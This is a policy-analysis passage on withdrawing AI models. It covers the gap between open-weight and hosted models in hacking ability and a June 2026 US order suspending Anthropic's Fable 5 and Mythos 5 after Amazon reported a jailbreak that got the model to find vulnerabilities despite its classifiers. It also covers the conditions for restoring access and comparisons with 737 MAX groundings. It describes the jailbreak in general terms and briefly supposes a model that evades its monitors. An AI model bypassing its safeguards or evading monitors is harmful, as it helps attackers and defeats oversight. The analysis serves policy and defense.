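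Deleting a model's page may not remove the model even from that website. In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users kept copies there. Governments have few powers to remove a model more completely. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only models that a company hosts or offers in a similar way, and the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

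For open models, most of the safety work has to come before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop tests that assume users will remove a model's safeguards. They worry that without such tests, a frightened government will ban open models, perhaps including foreign ones on American servers. They also warn that the standard for clearing an open model for release may be prohibitively high, because attackers can remove its safeguards later.

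A developer can also host an open model before releasing its weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed releasing the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A fallback rule could make such a period compulsory for the most capable models. If the period lasted three months, for example, the developer could still withdraw the model completely if a trigger occurred in that time. That would be too short for a flaw like the hospital's jailbreak, which came to light after eight months, but a longer wait would do more harm to the people who need the weights.

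### How far open models trail hosted ones

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the latest estimate for hacking ability, dated October 16, 2026. It found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored as high as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January.

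AISI got similar results in July with GLM-5.2, the previous version. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its later figure isn't evidence that the gap has widened again.

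Test scores may understate the gap between open and hosted models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that hosted models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest American hosted models. The gap also depends on the test. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

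All these estimates measure past gaps, but a provider considering a withdrawal needs to know how soon an open model will match its own model's current abilities. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which the open model DeepSeek R1 matched on one benchmark after 4.3 months. Nobody could have known that figure when o1-preview came out in September 2024. The next gap could be longer. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with two hosted models, and doesn't claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

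### What the gap means for a withdrawal

Withdrawing a hosted model because it is too good at hacking protects people only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. If an open model matches it 6.5 months after the hosted model's release, a withdrawal at two months protects people for at most 4.5 months, and a withdrawal at seven months provides almost no protection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of the hosted model does $40 million of damage a month and that withdrawing it costs its users $15 million a month. Withdrawing it after two months gains $25 million a month for 4.5 months, or about $112 million. If the open model arrives after four months, the gain is only $50 million. After that, each month of withdrawal costs users $15 million and prevents no damage, assuming that attackers have all switched to the open model. A rule for this kind of danger should therefore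 require a review as soon as an open model passes the same test.

Keeping the hosted model off after that point might even make attacks harder to stop. A provider can watch for suspicious requests on its own servers and block the accounts behind them, but it can't see what people do with an open model on their own computers. But four and a half months is long enough to repair many security flaws, and a provider can too easily excuse doing nothing by arguing that attackers will soon have the same ability anyway.

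That time helps only if defenders use it. The provider could keep the model available to defenders it has checked, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks might be enough in cybersecurity, where companies can patch their software. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, so six months would be far too short to prepare for a model that helped people make biological weapons.

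Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. No company can now stop people from using GLM-5.3 this way, so the remedy is for Firefox to deliver its fixes faster.

The gap also depends on what attackers can afford. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best hosted models within about a year. Until the small models catch up, many attackers have to rent machines to run the larger open models, which gives cloud companies some chance to stop them. AISI found that renting is cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

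None of this applies when the danger lies in one model rather than in an ability that other models will soon have. If the dosing assistant proposes overdoses, withdrawing it protects patients no matter how good open models are. The same is true of a hosted model that evades its monitors, as long as its substitute doesn't also evade them.

### The case for open release

The main argument for open weights is that nobody else can take them away from users. AISI lists as a benefit that users can rely on a model no provider can change or retire. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, adapt it to its own wards, and pay only for computing power. Open weights also make some safety research possible, including some of AISI's own.

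This independence became more valuable after the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two hosted models, including allied governments. A country that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a foreign official's mistake, a provider's bankruptcy or a dispute over terms of use. But whoever runs the model also has to find and fix its faults, and a small hospital may be much worse at that than a large AI company.

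Open models can also help with defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reported. A critic, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both have a point, because a company with skilled security staff gains a lot from a capable open model, but many organizations that criminals attack have no such staff.

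The case for open release is strongest for models whose worst misuse would do limited harm, and weakest for those that could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Most open models in use today are far from being that dangerous, and some would make good substitutes for hosted models. A hospital could keep an older open model on its own machines, test it every month against known correct doses, and switch to it when the hosted one failed. The provider couldn't retire it, and no government could switch it off remotely. If the hospital found a fault in it, the chief pharmacist could turn it off without asking anyone, but she would have to do it herself because nobody outside the hospital could.

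## The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 and its reversal

Customers of two new hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lost access to both by about ten o'clock on the evening of June 12, 2026, because Anthropic had received a letter from the US Commerce Department that afternoon. A hospital running an open model on its own machines would not have been affected. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. It lifted the controls 18 days later.

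### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking.

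Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Another source told Axios only that officials knew of the release and didn't object.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models in its data centers, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, by prompting it in a particular way. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

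On Thursday, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

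The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

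In principle, Americans could have kept using both models. But US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

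### What each side argued

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Freifeld reported. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said Anthropic could hardly call a bypass minor, since it had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

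Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

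Besides worrying about the jailbreak, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, though it is unclear how they learned of this. Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Project Glasswing was another source of distrust. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the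 government asked. If these reports are right, fixing the jailbreak alone could not have resolved all of officials' concerns.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

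Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale that gives a jailbreak a low score for capability gain if weaker, widely available models can do the same. Because the company has been accused of carelessness, it is not the ideal author of such a scale.

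Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed it by June 14, and nearly 150 had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

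Stamos explained his reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He said Mythos is unusual because it can search a huge body of code for hours and then link the flaws it finds into a working attack. Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do that. Stamos works for an AI security start-up and has an interest in keeping such models available, but Moussouris drew much the same conclusion from the report.

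Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Two days before it, Amodei had published an essay that called for mandatory outside testing and presented Mythos as the leading example of AI's dangers. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security. Even Stamos thought Anthropic had exaggerated how far Mythos was ahead of other models. The warnings help explain why officials were alarmed, but they aren't evidence about what Amazon found. If companies learn that they can lose a product for warning frankly about it, they will give fewer warnings.

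Under the earlier calculation, withdrawing a model is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and the two sides differ on whether withdrawing Fable 5 did. If attackers can get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 does not reduce that chance. The government's best answer is that Amazon had shown the safeguards could be bypassed, and that the underlying model was stronger than any other on sale, so the next bypass might give attackers far more help. This worry had some basis, since a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" towards a much broader jailbreak on the day of the release, according to The Stack.

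Withdrawing Fable 5 early also caused little disruption, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on it in three days. A pause of a few days while experts examined the report would have been reasonable even on weak evidence, and Anthropic might have avoided the order by offering one. An 18-day withdrawal with no published standard is much harder to justify, when the only technique anyone had described gave attackers nothing new.

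### An export rule used as an off switch

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export, even if the general rules don't require one. The department has usually used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department doesn't publish the letters, and public restrictions often follow them.

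The letter's advantage is speed, since it took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy have a say in ordinary license applications. Kessler also said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

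*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the legal basis as novel in several ways. Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The regulations tie this second power to specific countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of allied countries.

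He also treated use of a hosted model as an export, although the user receives only answers, not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have that power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

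On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had used and whether his department had judged every company's models by the same standard. They also asked what would have to happen before he lifted the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The four included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who each introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns in July.

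### What users lost and what they switched to

Stamos thought it lucky that the government had acted against a model only a few days old. He expected company systems all over the world would have failed if the government had forced Anthropic to pull Opus 4.8. Most companies have no automatic way to switch to another model, he said, and those that do often haven't tested how well their software works with it.

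Some British politicians described larger losses. Al Carns, a former defense minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Neither is known to have named a hospital or patient harmed by the withdrawal. A hospital could have begun a trial in three days, but its wards could not have come to depend on the model in that time.

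The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. They were using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. The order was meant to keep the model from foreign spies. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA also lost access, although the agency may have been able to use earlier versions.

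The order also hindered the repair. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model they were supposed to fix. It also barred the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the safeguards. The Stack reported that Theo Bearman, a policy researcher, considered this one of the biggest unintended consequences. A fallback rule should exempt people repairing the system or checking the repair, whatever their nationality.

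For most Fable 5 customers, the easiest substitute was another Claude model. Anthropic started new sessions on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the strongest model left on the market. The Next Web reported that Fable 5 had beaten it on coding tests by more than ten percentage points, a gap that customers with long or difficult programming tasks would have noticed.

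Some looked for models that no American official could switch off. Three open-weight coding models came out between June 9 and June 13, though none in response to the order. One of them, Cohere's North Mini Code, can run on a single server chip. The Chinese company Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers at 5:21 p.m. on June 13, exactly a day after Lutnick's letter arrived, and promised to release the weights the following week.

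There are no reliable figures for how many customers switched. Kilo, which sells a coding tool, reported in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos to Work on the* that the open-weight model MiniMax M3 ranked third among the models its users chose on the routing service OpenRouter after the news broke. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, Stamos said companies were hurrying to sign backup contracts for open-weight models with suppliers outside the United States.

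The political effects are likely to outlast the outage. A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada should "build out and diversify". Tom's Hardware reported that France cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one. France's choice of supplier had little to do with a jailbreak, which shows that the effects of an order can spread far beyond the model's users.

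### How the order compares with a fallback rule

The government had published no trigger for withdrawing a model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at its level would have to go through the administration before release. That implies a trigger based on capability, but Fable 5's capability had not changed between Tuesday, when Anthropic released it with the government's knowledge, and Friday. The new factor was a report about its safeguards, and nobody had said how serious such a report had to be to trigger a withdrawal.

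It was less clear who was in charge than who had signed the order. Anthropic dealt with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department within two days. A rule naming one official and one technical adviser in advance would have given Amazon somewhere to send its report and might have avoided a chain of phone calls.

The measure was graduated in form, since it restricted only some users, but it became a full shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell those users from the rest. It also addressed the fear of foreign intelligence services much better than it addressed the jailbreak, which would work just as well for a criminal in the United States. Fable 5 already sent blocked questions about hacking to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have targeted the jailbreak more closely by widening that filter until it caught nearly every question about software security. Security teams would have lost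 the stronger model for a while, but everyone else could have kept using it.

Nobody had prepared a substitute for this purpose, but Anthropic's older models were still available because the company hadn't retired them and the order didn't cover them. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so it was a poor substitute if the replacement had to be free of the original's fault, but a good one if the government was worried about what a stronger model might do after a worse jailbreak.

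The condition for restoring access was the weakest part of the withdrawal. Sacks said that Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. By June 16 the talks had stalled. Stamos said that Anthropic had no idea how to get the model turned back on.

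### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model again. Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out that it was not clear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

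The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order made some sense, because the government could vet a hundred organizations more easily than it could establish what Fable 5 would do for millions of strangers, and because the first users could use the model to repair software. A fallback rule could likewise restore access for critical and trusted users before the public, provided that attackers couldn't easily get into the trusted users' accounts.

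Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. He said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. DW reported that, according to his letter, Anthropic had undertaken to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could still reimpose the controls.

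The technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

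This verdict is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards that Fable 5 had when Lutnick ordered the restrictions. Either the withdrawal was unnecessary, or officials wanted something beyond strong safeguards, such as closer cooperation.

Requests that Fable 5 blocks are rerouted to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may get much the same answer. The repair makes sense if the danger was what a bypass of the stronger model might lead to next. But then a high success rate against one known technique is only modest reassurance about techniques nobody has found yet.

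Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on a voluntary common standard. A team will watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and outside researchers can submit findings through a public program. These steps should make it less likely that a cabinet secretary hears about a jailbreak before anyone has agreed how serious it is. None of them commits Anthropic to withdrawing a model under any particular condition, or the government to a standard for returning one.

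### What a provider should have to show

A restoration rule has to define what counts as a repair. If it only requires the provider to fix the reported fault, the provider can comply, but attackers may reword their prompts. The strictest rule would require proof that no similar fault remains, which nobody can provide for jailbreaks. Under a workable standard between these two, the provider would show that the known fault is fixed and that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Outside testers would then have a set time, such as five days, to look for another fault of the same severity.

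The provider shouldn't judge its own repair, because it loses money every day the model is off. The official who ordered the withdrawal isn't ideal either, since a quick return may look like an admission of error. An outside tester could report publicly on whether the system meets the standard, and the official could then have a few days to accept the finding or explain in writing why not. CAISI could have made such a report in June, but the public learned of its verdict from one sentence in an Anthropic announcement.

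The amount of testing matters as much as who does it. The trigger for the dosing assistant was a jailbreak that produced an overdose for more than one in 100 test patients. Suppose the provider says it has fixed the fault, and a tester runs 100 test patients without an overdose. If the true rate were still one in 100, the tester would get that clean result 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100, the tester needs 299 patients in a row without an overdose. To be equally confident that it is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000.

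Invented patients cost almost nothing, so the hospital should ask for the 3,000. Another reason to make the standard for return stricter than the trigger is to avoid repeated switching. If both were one in 100, an assistant whose true rate was close to that could pass one week and fail the next, leaving the nurses unsure which system they would be using.

A rate measured per attempt can also make a system look safer than it is when the user is an attacker. If a filter stops a technique 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's figure is less worrying than this suggests, because the company says the leaked answers are of little use and because it can block an account that keeps trying. When one success is enough to kill someone, the standard should cover all of a determined attacker's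 attempts together.

### The two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

Stamos compared Anthropic's position with Boeing's. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds a plane, he said, Boeing knows why and knows exactly what it must do to get the plane flying again. This is true of how the FAA ends a grounding, but less so of how it begins one.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It didn't list the conditions for the plane's return at the time, because investigators were still working out the cause. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020, took public comments for 45 days, and issued the final version that November.

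Boeing had to supply new software that compares two sensors and doesn't keep overriding the pilot. Airlines had to install it, test the sensors, separate some wiring and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including simulator sessions. The requirements were public, and a mechanic could check most of them one plane at a time. European regulators reviewed the plane themselves and cleared it two months later.

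This process took 20 months, which is longer than many AI models stay on the market. A provider facing one like it would abandon the model and release another. But the FAA can also publish conditions quickly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. Eighteen days later, it approved detailed instructions for inspecting the panels and their bolts, and allowed planes that passed to fly again.

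| | 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the order | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Panel lost in flight, no deaths | Reported jailbreak, no confirmed harm |
| Time until return was allowed | 20 months | 18 days | 18 days |
| Conditions for return | New software, wiring changes, sensor tests, pilot training | Inspection and repair of every panel | No published test; new classifier and promises to cooperate |
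| Conditions published before return | Yes, with public comment | Yes | No |

The Commerce Department published no conditions, though it could have said what share of jailbreak attempts the safeguards had to stop, and who would test them, without revealing the prompts. Urgency doesn't explain the omission, because the second grounding and the withdrawal of Fable 5 took the same number of days. Secrecy explains it a little better, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers.

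The comparison has limits. A bolt is either in place or missing, but every model has some undiscovered jailbreak, so the conditions for restoring an AI system will have to include a rate or a level of severity, and people will argue about the number. Airlines also return planes to service one at a time, while a provider can restore a hosted model to everyone within minutes. Providers would be wise to start with a few users.

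### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

Homeland Security probably couldn't have used the AI Kill Switch Act against Fable 5, because a jailbreak alone isn't a covered incident. An official might call it a loss of control because Anthropic never intended Fable 5 to help with hacking, but Amazon's researchers found the behavior in testing, which the bill excludes. The suspected Chinese access wouldn't have counted either, because the bill doesn't list theft or unauthorized use as covered incidents. On a literal reading, Fable 5 would also have failed the bill's revenue test, since it had earned nothing the year before.

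The bill also would not prevent a repeat, because it leaves the Commerce Department's export powers as they are. According to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for new models. The bill would require providers to be able to suspend particular users, but it would not require them to know users' nationalities, so another order against foreign nationals could again lead to a shutdown for everyone.

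In June, Obernolte and Lieu asked Lutnick what would end the order. Of the two House bills, only Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require officials to answer that question.
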